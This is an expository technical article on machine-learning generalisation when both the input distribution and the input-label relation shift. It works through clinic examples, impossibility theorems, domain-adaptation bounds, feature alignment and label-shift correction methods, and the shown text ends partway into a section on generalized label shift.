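# Out-of-distribution generalisation when inputs and labels shift together

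## What changes when inputs and labels shift together

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to predict correctly on data that differ statistically from its training data. The inputs can change, as when a wildlife camera moves to a new forest, or the relationship between inputs and labels can change, as when a phrase that once marked an email as junk starts appearing in ordinary invoices. The two changes often occur together. The combination is generally harder to handle than either change alone, but how much harder depends heavily on what has changed.

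### Training data, test data and one shared distribution

Most work on the subject concerns supervised learning. A developer collects pairs (x, y), where the input x might be a photograph, a patient's record or an email, and the label y is the right answer for that input, such as "cat", "pneumonia" or "spam". A training algorithm then searches for a function f that predicts y from x with few mistakes. Before training, the developer sets aside some of the pairs at random, and afterwards counts f's mistakes on them. The algorithm never had access to this held-out test set, so f can't do well on it by memorising the training pairs.

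The count of mistakes on held-out pairs is a guide to future performance only if future pairs resemble the collected ones. The usual assumption is that all pairs, past and future, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are independent draws from one joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Under that assumption, the share of mistakes on a large held-out set is close to the true error, which Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define in *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* as the expected share of pairs from the whole distribution for which f(x) ≠ y. Theoretical guarantees are a poor substitute for this count. For a small network trained on 50,000 handwritten digits, they calculate that a classical guarantee puts the true error below the training error plus 1.185, which is uninformative because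 an error rate cannot exceed 1.

A random split cannot detect a change of distribution, since both parts come from the same collection. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that a random split is good enough for testing ordinary generalisation, but that for an out-of-distribution test the tester must decide which shift to create and how to divide the data to create it. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution, which produced the pairs the model learned from, and the test distribution, which produced the pairs it is later given.

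### Two ways to write one distribution

A joint distribution splits into parts in two equally correct ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first product describes drawing an input from p(x) and then its label from p(y|x), the probability of each label given that input. The second describes drawing a label from p(y) and then an input from p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within that class. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts shifts by which of these four distributions change between training and test.

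Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). In an example from *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024), the users of a spam filter receive much longer emails from senders in another time zone, but an email with given features is as likely to be spam as before. Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, half of the training emails might be spam but only a tenth of those in the real inbox, with the features within each class distributed as before. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), and the name fits best when a definition changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

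Joint shift is a change in both p(x) and p(y|x). Raschka's example is a spam filter trained on email from 2020 and used on email from 2023, when the phishing schemes and language are new and people may also define spam differently. Some authors use "concept shift" only for cases where p(x) stays the same, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know. Others, as in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), require only that p(y|x) change. The looser definition applies below, so a joint shift is a concept shift in which the inputs also change.

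The support of a distribution is the set of inputs or labels to which it gives positive probability. With continuous inputs, a single point usually has probability zero, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard refinement, under which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability. Support mismatch occurs when the test distribution gives positive probability to a region where the training distribution gives none. This happens, for example, when a cat-and-dog classifier trained only on photographs is given cartoons.

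Support mismatch makes the definitions of shift ambiguous as well as harming the model. Training data determine p(y|x) only for inputs that can occur in training, so training on photographs leaves the probability of "cat" given a cartoon undetermined. Chen and Xia prove that the average change in p(y|x) over the test inputs is then not uniquely determined. The data therefore cannot establish whether the move from photographs to cartoons is a pure covariate shift. People decide this using outside knowledge that a drawing of a cat should also be labelled "cat".

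### Other names for the same shifts

Terminology for these shifts varies between papers, and the same term can have different meanings. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists six terms for distribution shift in general. Most of the definitions of covariate shift it cites are compatible with a fixed p(y|x), but one requires p(y|x) to change.

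Papers use "label distribution" in two senses. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026), it means p(y), the frequency of each label. Chen and Xia write "conditional label distributions" for p(y|x). *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) has both usages in a single section. A statement that "the inputs and the label distribution both shifted" can therefore mean that either p(y) or p(y|x) changed along with the inputs. From here on, "label frequencies" means p(y) and "the relation between inputs and labels" means p(y|x).

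"Semantic shift" is also ambiguous. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), it means the appearance of classes absent from training. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), it means a change in p(y), though the intended case is unseen classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) even uses the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift. From here on, "novel class" means a class absent from training, and plain label shift involves only classes present in training.

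### A cough before and during an outbreak

Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough may normally be weak evidence of pneumonia but become much stronger evidence in an epidemic, even though the disease produces the same symptoms. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy cough. Of 1,000 patients, 80 of the 100 sick and 180 of the 900 healthy cough. That makes 260 patients who cough (26%), of whom 80 (31%) are sick. Now suppose an outbreak raises the share of patients with the disease to 50%, while the sick and the healthy cough at the same rates as before. Then 400 of the 500 sick and 100 of the 500 healthy cough, so half of all patients cough, and 80% of those who cough are sick.

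Only p(y) has changed in the second factorisation, but both parts of the first have changed. In p(x), the share of coughers rose from 26% to 50%, and in p(y|x), the probability that a cougher is sick rose from 31% to 80%. A model that outputs the more probable diagnosis would have called every patient healthy before the outbreak and been wrong about 10% of them. During the outbreak, the same model is wrong about 50% of patients, while the rule "coughers are sick" would be wrong about only 20%.

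The clinic can still correct its predictions with one number, the new disease rate. The odds of disease rose from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9, so by Bayes' rule the clinic can multiply every patient's old odds by 9. For patients who cough, the odds go from 80:180 to 720:180, which gives the correct probability of 80%. For the others, the odds go from 20:720 to 180:720, which gives 20% instead of less than 3%. The clinic can estimate the new disease rate from undiagnosed patients, as long as 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy patients still cough. So knowing that p(x) and p(y|x) have both changed is not enough to tell whether the shift can be corrected.

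González and colleagues explain that label shift changes p(y|x), although at first glance it should not, since what it means to belong to a class has not changed. Raschka's book defines label shift as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) fixed, but in the clinic example p(y|x) changes. It can stay fixed under label shift when the classes never overlap. If all the sick coughed and none of the healthy did, a cough would mean disease before and during the outbreak, and the outbreak would be both a label shift and a covariate shift.

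In older work, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors of the joint distribution change, as rarer than the rest and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". They choose the factorisation by cause: p(x) p(y|x) where the inputs determine the label, as a card-holder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and p(y) p(x|y) where the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. The outbreak is therefore not one of the shifts they set aside, but it would be if the symptoms changed as well, say because a new variant caused less coughing.

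Some joint shifts still have structure. Tasche analyses "factorizable" joint shifts, in which the ratio of test probability to training probability is the product of a function of the input and a function of the label. Any such shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. In the clinic, for example, the disease spreads, and then worried people with coughs start to come in more often than people without coughs.

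The claim that joint shifts are rare has held up less well. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) calls them "more common than not in healthcare". It defines them more loosely, as several components of p(x, y) changing at once, so the two statements do not quite contradict each other. The paper also describes how a single hidden cause can have the same effect as the disease rate in the clinic. If an unrecorded variable influences both inputs and labels, a change in how common it is can shift p(x) and p(y|x) together while every underlying mechanism stays the same.

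Statistics alone may not reveal the cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs differ and give more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, but this helps little. The inputs differ because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the devices.

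### A class that training never contained

A novel class is the extreme case. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) treats it as one more label, whose probability in training is zero. The clinic's repair fails here because it relies on the ratio of new to old frequencies, and the old frequency is zero. For the same reason, Lipton and colleagues require the training data to contain examples of every class that occurs at test time.

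When a new label appears, the inputs usually change too. For example, a model that sorts photographs into cars and lorries may receive a picture of a tram. The image is unlike any in training, and its correct label is not on the model's list, so the support mismatch affects both inputs and labels. A classifier that must divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes can only label the tram as a car or a lorry.

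COVID-19 was a novel class for diagnostic models. Butler and colleagues note that ICD-10, the international list of diagnoses, had no code for the disease until April 2020, and that earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A new class can also have inputs that look like those of known classes. If a clinic records only whether patients cough, a coughing patient with a new disease has the same record as any other coughing patient, and no method for detecting novel classes could tell them apart.

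### What the developer knows about the test distribution

Yu and colleagues group evaluation methods by whether labelled, unlabelled or no test data are available, and the same division matters for correcting a model.

A developer who has no test data in advance has to assume that something will stay the same after deployment. Researchers call this domain generalisation. Partovi Nia and colleagues point out that if the training and test distributions are unrelated, there is no hope of a model that does well on the second. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags test inputs that a model should not classify because they differ from its training data, also has to be developed without test data. As Garg and colleagues observe, its developers have no unlabelled sample that contains the novel class.

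Unlabelled test data turn the task into domain adaptation. The clinic now sees who coughs, so it can detect a change in p(x), but it has no diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of X-rays for months and then 5% one January. The model has not changed, so the inputs must have. It is harder to tell what the new inputs imply about the diagnoses, because the table gives three ways for coughing to reach 50% of patients.

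| What happened | Patients who are sick | Sick who cough | Healthy who cough | All who cough | Coughers who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| The disease spreads | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| The clinic invites people with coughs | 17% | 92% | 42% | 50% | 31% |
| Smoke makes healthy people cough | 10% | 80% | 47% | 50% | 16% |

The spread of the disease is a label shift, and the invitation is a covariate shift. The smoke causes a joint shift, even though the disease rate stays the same. The inputs have the same distribution in all three cases, but the probability that someone with a cough has the disease is 80%, 31% and 16% respectively. The problem is general. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. A pure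 concept shift can be even harder to detect. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the limiting case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The inputs do not change at all, so unlabelled data cannot reveal the shift.

A few labelled test examples can help tell these cases apart. If the clinic tests 20 coughers, it should find about 16 sick in the outbreak, 6 after the invitation and 3 in the smoke. Twenty tests are therefore enough to identify the outbreak, but telling the invitation from the smoke takes more, perhaps a hundred, where the expected counts are 31 and 16. More generally, Tasche notes that labelled pairs from both distributions allow an estimate of the whole ratio between them, provided the test distribution puts no probability where the training distribution has none. Raschka likewise thinks a joint shift may be manageable when there are enough new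 labels for retraining.

The clinic example has only two possible inputs, but a photograph can have millions of pixels, and a handful of labels will determine the new relation between inputs and labels only if the developer assumes that it changed in some simple way. When the task has changed altogether, such as from distinguishing cats from dogs to distinguishing white animals from black ones, *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends collecting new labels and training from scratch.

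## Theorems on why the combined shift is harder

Without labels from the test distribution, some errors are unavoidable whatever algorithm a developer uses. A very small example is enough to prove it.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose training inputs come in two equally common kinds, a and b. Every a has label 1 and every b has label 0. At test time, 30% of inputs are a, 30% are b and 40% are a new kind, c. The developer has the labelled training pairs and a large unlabelled sample of test inputs, and so knows that c exists and how common it is.

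The label of c is 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, while a and b have the same labels in both. The developer's data are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm produces the same rule in both. That rule mislabels every c in one of the worlds, so no fixed rule can guarantee an error below 0.4. Tossing a coin for each c reduces the expected error to 0.2 in both worlds, and no randomised rule can guarantee less. More training data would not help, because every extra training pair is another a or b.

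Both worlds count as covariate shifts because a and b keep their labels and the training data do not determine a label for c. If the labels of a and b may also change, the rule is wrong about every input in at least one world that fits the data, so its error can reach 1.

The combined shift is worse than either shift alone when the concept shift is limited. A concept shift that could relabel everything would do the same damage without any new inputs. Suppose instead that at most a tenth of the a's and b's change their labels. A rule that keeps the old labels then has an error of at most 0.1 with no new inputs, and at most 0.4 with new inputs but no relabelling. With both, its error can reach 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

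### Reweighting the training errors

Covariate shift is far more manageable when every test input could also have occurred in training. The developer can then give each training pair the weight

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

and average the weighted mistakes. Multiplying p_train(x) p(y|x) by w(x) gives p_test(x) p(y|x), which is the test distribution, so on a large sample this average equals the test error. The method is called importance weighting.

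In the clinic from the previous section, inviting people with coughs raises their share of patients from 26% to 50%, so each cougher in the old records gets a weight of 50/26, or 1.92. Everyone else gets 50/74, or 0.68. In the old records, the rule "everyone is healthy" is wrong about the 8% of patients who were sick and coughed and the 2% who were sick and did not. Its weighted error is 8% × 1.92 + 2% × 0.68, or about 17%, which is the true share of sick patients after the invitation.

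The outbreak and the smoke also raise the share of coughers to 50%, so they produce the same weights and the same error estimate of 17%. The true error is 50% for the outbreak and 10% for the smoke. When p(y|x) has changed, importance weighting estimates the error for the new inputs under the old p(y|x), and the mistake can't be detected from the calculation.

The method also fails on new inputs, because the weight of c would be 0.4 divided by zero. Inputs that are rare in training cause a milder problem. If an input makes up 1 in 10,000 training examples and 1 in 10 test examples, its weight is 1,000, and the estimate depends on a handful of training pairs.

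### A bound with a joint-error term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that p(y|x) stays the same. Their theorem concerns problems with two labels and a fixed set H of candidate rules, such as all linear classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

ε_test(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½d + s + λ

Here ε_train(h) and ε_test(h) are the rule's true errors on the two distributions.

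The term ½d measures how far the inputs have moved, based on disagreements between rules in H. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of these rules, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs. This definition does not use labels, so a developer can estimate ½d from unlabelled samples, in practice by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs.

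The term s allows for the error in that estimate. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution,

s = 4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs to which rules in H can assign every possible combination of labels.

The last term, λ, is the joint error. It is the smallest sum of training-distribution error and test-distribution error that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H works well on both distributions, so a rule learned from training labels is unlikely to work well on the test distribution.

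To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong at test time, either h* is wrong too or h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, the fraction of inputs on which they disagree is at most ½d higher at test time than in training. They can disagree on a training input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their training disagreement is at most ε_train(h) + ε_train(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound, apart from s.

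In the example with a, b and c, let H contain all eight possible rules. Two rules that differ only on c never disagree in training but disagree on 40% of test inputs, so ½d is 0.4. If a and b keep their labels, some rule labels every input correctly, so λ is 0. Ignoring s, a rule with no training error then has a test error of at most 0.4. If a and b swap labels, λ is 0.6 and the bound rises to 1. These bounds are exactly the worst cases found above. But s is large even for this toy problem. At 95% confidence, it adds 0.32 to the bound with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and still adds 0.04 with a million from each.

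The serious difficulty is λ, which nobody can estimate without test labels. The developer sees the same data whether a and b have kept their labels or swapped them, so that data is consistent with both λ = 0 and λ = 0.6.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a bound in which the change in labelling appears as a separate term. The bound measures the change in inputs over all possible sets of inputs, which is impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They expected the change in labelling to be small in practice and concentrated on the inputs, but that expectation fails under a joint shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) argues more broadly that theorems of this type rarely guarantee high accuracy, because they bound the test error by the distance between the distributions.

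### Why covariate shift is not enough

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that learning can fail even under pure covariate shift, where p(y|x) does not change. They study covariate shift together with two conditions that correspond to small terms in the bound: the training and test inputs are similar, and some rule in H has a low error on both distributions. Under covariate shift and only one of these conditions, no algorithm without labelled test examples is guaranteed to learn successfully.

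In the a, b and c example, the training and test inputs are not similar, so a fixed rule can be wrong about every c even though covariate shift holds and λ is 0. If all the test data were c, the error could be 1.

For the other condition, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with even numbers used for training and odd numbers for the test. H contains the rules that give one label to all numbers above some cut-off and the other label to the rest. In training, even numbers above 500 have label 1 and the others have label 0. Any two cut-off rules disagree on nearly the same share of odd numbers as of even numbers, so ½d is close to zero. The odd numbers may follow the same pattern as the even ones or the opposite pattern. Both cases are covariate shifts, because no number occurs in both training and test. A rule that is perfect in training is perfect at test in the first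 case and always wrong in the second.

A person would call the reversed pattern in the odd-number example a concept shift, but no test input occurs in training, so no input has both a training label and a test label to compare. The same is true of the photographs and cartoons in the previous section. Even two photographs are almost never identical pixel by pixel, so the covariate-shift assumption is useful only with a further assumption about which inputs should have similar labels.

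Ben David and colleagues also show that importance weighting cannot be relied on in general. Some pairs of tasks cannot be distinguished using the available data, yet weighting greatly improves the learned rule for one task and makes it much worse for the other.

Stronger assumptions help, but learning can still require a lot of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, assumes that the two distributions are closely related and that a small class contains a perfect rule for the test task. Even then, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

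### When aligning features makes things worse

The bound with λ suggested a strategy for deep networks. A network converts each input into features, a list of numbers from which its last layer predicts the label. If the network learned features that had the same distribution for training and test inputs, ½d would be zero, and ordinary training would reduce ε_train(h). Many methods use this strategy. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), for example, trains a second network to distinguish training features from test features, and trains the main network to produce features that the second network cannot tell apart.

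*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this strategy fully meets its own objective but ruins test accuracy. Training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. Test inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above. A single rule that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½, and label 0 elsewhere, classifies every training and test input correctly.

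Now let the features be x + 1 for training inputs and x − 1 for test inputs. Both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they align perfectly. But training features have label 1 above ½, and test features have label 1 below ½. At every point, any rule is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its two errors always add up to 1, and a rule with no training error is wrong about every test input. In terms of the 2010 bound, this choice of features reduces ½d to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1.

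Before alignment, one rule fitted both distributions, so the shift could be treated as a covariate shift. The aligned features turned it into a complete concept shift. A mirrored alignment, with the feature 2 − x for test inputs, would have matched both the features and the labels. Test features would again spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 above ½ as in training. A learner with only training labels and unlabelled test inputs cannot tell which alignment is right, so this is another example of two possible worlds that produce the same data.

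To make the concept shift visible, Zhao and colleagues replace λ with an explicit term. Write f_train(x) and f_test(x) for the probability of label 1 given x in the two distributions. Their bound is

ε_test(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + D + min{ E_train|f_train − f_test|, E_test|f_train − f_test| }

where D measures the change in inputs much as ½d does. The last term is the average change in labelling, taken over training inputs or over test inputs, whichever is smaller. Under covariate shift it is zero, and under a joint shift D and the labelling term both contribute.

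The proof requires f_train and f_test to belong to H, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. Without it, the inequality can fail. Suppose H contains only the rule "always 0", and one unchanged labelling function gives label 0 to all training inputs and label 1 to all test inputs. Every term on the right is then zero, but the test error is 1. The older bound still holds here because λ is 1. The condition matters in practice because an H large enough to contain the true labelling also tends to make D larger.

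Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a level of error that no method can avoid if it aligns features while the label frequencies differ. They measure differences between distributions by the Jensen–Shannon distance J, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If J(labels) is at least as large as J(features), then

ε_train(h) + ε_test(h) ≥ ½ (J(labels) − J(features))²

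When alignment makes the feature distributions identical in training and at test, the model predicts each label with the same frequency in both. If the true label frequencies differ, the model must make errors in training, at test, or both. Using separate feature maps for the two distributions does not help, because the argument depends only on the features they produce.

In the clinic's outbreak, the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 50%. With perfectly aligned features, the formula gives a combined error of at least 0.07. Counting errors directly gives a much higher lower bound. A model that calls a share r of patients sick in both periods is wrong about at least |r − 0.1| of the old patients and |r − 0.5| of the new ones, and these add up to at least 0.4. In the interval example, the label frequencies are equal, so the formula's lower bound is 0, although the errors add up to 1.

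Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a corresponding lower bound in their 2020 paper *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. To address the problem, they assume generalized label shift, which means that some features keep the same distribution within each class. The direct count also works for any number of classes. If the features are perfectly aligned, the source and target errors add up to at least half the sum of the absolute changes in label frequency.

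Zhao and colleagues tested whether alignment eventually does harm by training a DANN to transfer between three digit-image datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which have different label frequencies. In the four transfers they plot, test accuracy rose quickly in fewer than 10 iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training distribution kept improving. The lower bound would lead us to expect this decline, but aligning the wrong classes with each other, as in the interval example, could also cause it.

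### Measuring concept shift when the supports differ

The labelling term in the bound of Zhao and colleagues can depend on how the labelling functions are extended to new inputs. In their interval example, averaging |f_train − f_test| over test inputs requires values of f_train between 1 and 2, where no training input occurs. They extend f_train as 1 for everything above −½ and f_test as 1 for everything below 1½, which makes the term ½. Extending both functions by the rule that labels all training and test inputs correctly would make it 0, and extending each to contradict the other would make it 1, although all three choices agree with both distributions.

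Chen and Xia prove this ambiguity for support mismatch in general. Replacing p(y|x) with any constant in a region with zero training probability leaves every training average unchanged but changes the average over test inputs.

Their solution is to compare labels at nearby inputs when there are no identical ones. They pair training inputs with test inputs according to a transport plan γ, a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which x follows p_train and x′ follows p_test. Optimal transport chooses the plan with the smallest average distance between x and x′. The entropic version that they use adds a penalty for departing from random pairing. The covariate shift is the resulting minimum,

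S_X = min over γ of { average distance(x, x′) + β · KL(γ ‖ p_train × p_test) }

where KL is the relative entropy between the plan and random pairing, and β sets the size of the penalty. If γ* is the best plan, the concept shift is

S_Y|X = average over pairs from γ* of W( p_train(y|x), p_test(y|x′) )

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two label distributions. When every input has a single certain label, W is simply the distance between the two labels. As γ* pairs only inputs that actually occur, S_Y|X never requires p_train(y|x) outside the training support.

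The penalty makes the plan unique. In the interval example, every test input lies to the right of every training input, so every plan has the same average distance, 2. Sliding the training interval to the right pairs only inputs with opposite labels, while sliding and flipping it pairs only inputs with equal labels. With β = 0, both plans are optimal, and the concept shift could be 1 or 0. With any β above zero, random pairing is the only optimal plan because it has no penalty, and the concept shift is ½.

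So S_Y|X has a definite value, but in this example it is ½ even though one rule labels every input correctly in both distributions. The measure counts any difference in labels between paired inputs as concept shift, even if the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the paired inputs are just far apart. It is best understood as the label disagreement left after matching inputs as closely as possible.

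With these definitions, Chen and Xia prove that

ε_test(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + L_h · L′ · S_X + L · S_Y|X

Here the errors are average losses. L_h is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change when its input moves by one unit. L and L′ limit how fast the loss can change with the true label and with the prediction, respectively. Within each pair, moving from x to x′ changes the prediction by at most L_h times the distance between them, which changes the loss by at most L′L_h times that distance. The change of label adds at most L times the distance between the labels. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound. It covers regression, problems with many classes, and labels that are uncertain given the input.

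### Estimating the two shifts from data

Estimating S_X is difficult when inputs have many dimensions, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. Chen and Xia split the training and test samples in half and measure the distance between the two halves of each sample, which is due to sampling alone. They subtract the average square of these distances from the average squared distance between training and test halves, and take the square root.

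The estimate of S_Y|X is the average label distance over the paired examples. Noisy labels inflate it, because paired labels then differ even without a concept shift. In a simulation with a true concept shift of 1.0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raised the estimate by 0.14, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 raised it by 10.3.

Estimating S_Y|X requires labelled test data, so the two-worlds problem remains, because the bound depends on whether c is a 1 or a 0 only through c's labels. An earlier version of the work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), claims that its method, DataShifts, can accurately predict errors before deployment. It can do this only if someone first labels data from the new setting. Otherwise, it is a way to explain a failure afterwards.

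Chen and Xia tried it on three tasks.

| Task | Data | Where they measured the shifts | Bound compared with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the temperature at which a mutated enzyme changes state | 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families; 60 families for training, 120 for testing | 20 input features | Mostly just above the error |
| Coloured digits, two classes | 70,000 images | 128 learned features | Rises and falls with the error |
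| PACS, object recognition across visual styles | 9,991 images | 2,048 learned features | Much looser, but with the same trend within each training run |

The enzyme data come from a public competition in which thousands of participants struggled to predict results for a new family. Chen and Xia attribute the failure mainly to concept shift, which was large across families. This is the most informative of the three results because it distinguishes concept shift from poor coverage of the input features, which test error alone cannot do. Better coverage would not have been enough if similar feature values went with different temperatures in different families. However, the 20 features may leave out whatever distinguishes the families, and a missing input can look exactly like a change in p(y|x).

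The experiments on the two image tasks compared ordinary training with CORAL and MMD, two methods that make feature distributions more alike. They used 20 random settings per method and test domain, and computed the bound at 50 points during each selected training run. On coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, CORAL and MMD had smaller bounds and lower errors than ordinary training. Aligning features can therefore help, although the interval example shows that it can also ruin performance.

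For an ordinarily trained model on the coloured-digit test domain with reversed colours, the estimated concept shift was between 1.45 and 1.49 for all values of β from 0.001 to 0.2. If two different labels count as a distance of 2, as they usually do when each class is coded as a separate 0-or-1 variable and the differences are added up, then nearly three quarters of the paired images had different labels. Those pairs were close in the model's features, so the features grouped images by something other than the digit.

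Chen and Xia also compared their bound with that of Zhao and colleagues on artificial data with 10 input dimensions. They knew the true labelling everywhere in this data, so they could calculate the concept-shift term in the older bound. Their bound became the tighter one as either kind of shift grew.

### The price of smoothness

The bound is useful only when L_h is small, and for many classifiers it is large or infinite. A rule that jumps from 0 to 1 at a cut-off has no finite Lipschitz constant. For logistic regression, which replaces the jump with a smooth slope, L_h is a quarter of the length of the weight vector. If that length is 20, L_h is 5, so moving all inputs by one unit can add as much as 5 to a bound on an error that cannot exceed 1.

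The constants L and L′ depend on the loss. Both are 1 for the absolute difference between label and prediction. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, predicted probabilities must stay at least a away from 0 and 1, and L′ is then 1/a. If a model can be 99% confident, a is 0.01 and the covariate-shift term is multiplied by 100.

For large networks such as ResNet-50, the image model used on PACS, L_h is difficult to calculate. Chen and Xia therefore treat the learned features as the inputs and apply the bound only to the last layer, whose Lipschitz constant has a simple formula. This changes what S_X and S_Y|X measure, because the features depend on the model and the point in training. As the interval example shows, features can also create a concept shift that was absent from the raw inputs. A large S_Y|X for a deep network may mean that the relationship between images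 and labels has changed, or that the network maps images with different labels to similar features.

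## Theorems on when the combined shift can be corrected

Without test labels, a developer can rule out one of two possible worlds only by assuming that something stays the same between training and test. Several such assumptions are enough to recover the new relation between inputs and labels. Looser assumptions cover more kinds of shift, but they require richer inputs or information from outside the data.

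### Label shift

Label shift is the strictest of these assumptions: p_test(x|y) = p_train(x|y) for every class y. In the clinic, 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy cough whatever the disease rate. If a share q of patients is sick and half of all patients cough, then

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5

and q is 0.5.

Photographs have too many possible values for an equation of this kind, so Lipton and colleagues replace each input with the output of an existing classifier. The output depends only on the input, so under label shift the classifier calls the same share of each class "sick" as it did before. Let C_ij be the share of held-out training examples that have label j and get prediction i, and let μ_i be the share of test inputs that get prediction i. If w_j is the new frequency of class j divided by its old frequency, then μ = Cw, and therefore

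w = C⁻¹ μ

For a classifier that calls every cougher sick, the clinic's equations are

0.08 w_sick + 0.18 w_healthy = 0.5

0.02 w_sick + 0.72 w_healthy = 0.5

The solution is w_sick = 5 and w_healthy = 5/9. The disease is now five times as common, so its rate is 50%. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator for screening tests since the 1960s, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper.

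The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, but C must be invertible. The clinic's most accurate classifier before the outbreak fails this condition because it calls everyone healthy, so its predictions would be the same at any disease rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities in such cases. Here the probabilities are 31% for coughers and 3% for everyone else, which is enough to solve for q.

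The estimate of q is unreliable when C is nearly non-invertible. With 1,000 patients, the share who cough has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives q a standard error of about 2.6 points. If 30% of the sick coughed instead of 80%, the standard error of q would be about 14 points.

Saerens and colleagues (2002) solve the same problem by expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the missing labels and re-estimating the label frequencies from the guesses. In the form that Tasche gives, p(y) is the old frequency, q(y) is the current estimate of the new one, and the next estimate is

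q_new(y) = average over test inputs x of { [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x) / Σ_z [q(z)/p(z)] p(z|x) }

In the clinic, q starts at 10%. Half of the patients have a 31% probability of disease and half have 3%, so the first new estimate is 17%. Recalculating each patient's probability with a disease rate of 17% raises the estimate to 25%, and further rounds give 32%, 38% and eventually 50%. The first round uses the old p(y|x), so 17% is the correct disease rate if only p(x) has changed (covariate shift).

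Tasche proves that no round of the method makes the fit to the observed inputs worse. However, the method needs accurate probabilities from the model, and a good fit does not guarantee a unique answer. In Tasche's example, the label is a number and the input has only two possible values, one of which rises from 16% to 40% of cases. From three starting guesses, the method reproduced the 40% almost exactly each time but ended with clearly different distributions of the label, because one observed percentage cannot determine a whole distribution.

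Now suppose the disease stays at 10% while a cold makes half of the healthy patients cough. The share of coughers is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53%, and the label-shift equation gives q = 55%. The correction then raises a cougher's probability of disease from 31% to 83%, but the true probability has fallen to 15%. The old model's estimate would have been much closer. The clinic also gets no warning, because a label shift can produce any coughing rate from 20% to 80%.

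### Label shift in a learned feature

Label shift also fails whenever the same objects look different at test time, as synthetic and real images do. Generalized label shift requires only that some feature g(x) keep its distribution within each class:

p_test(g(x)|y) = p_train(g(x)|y)

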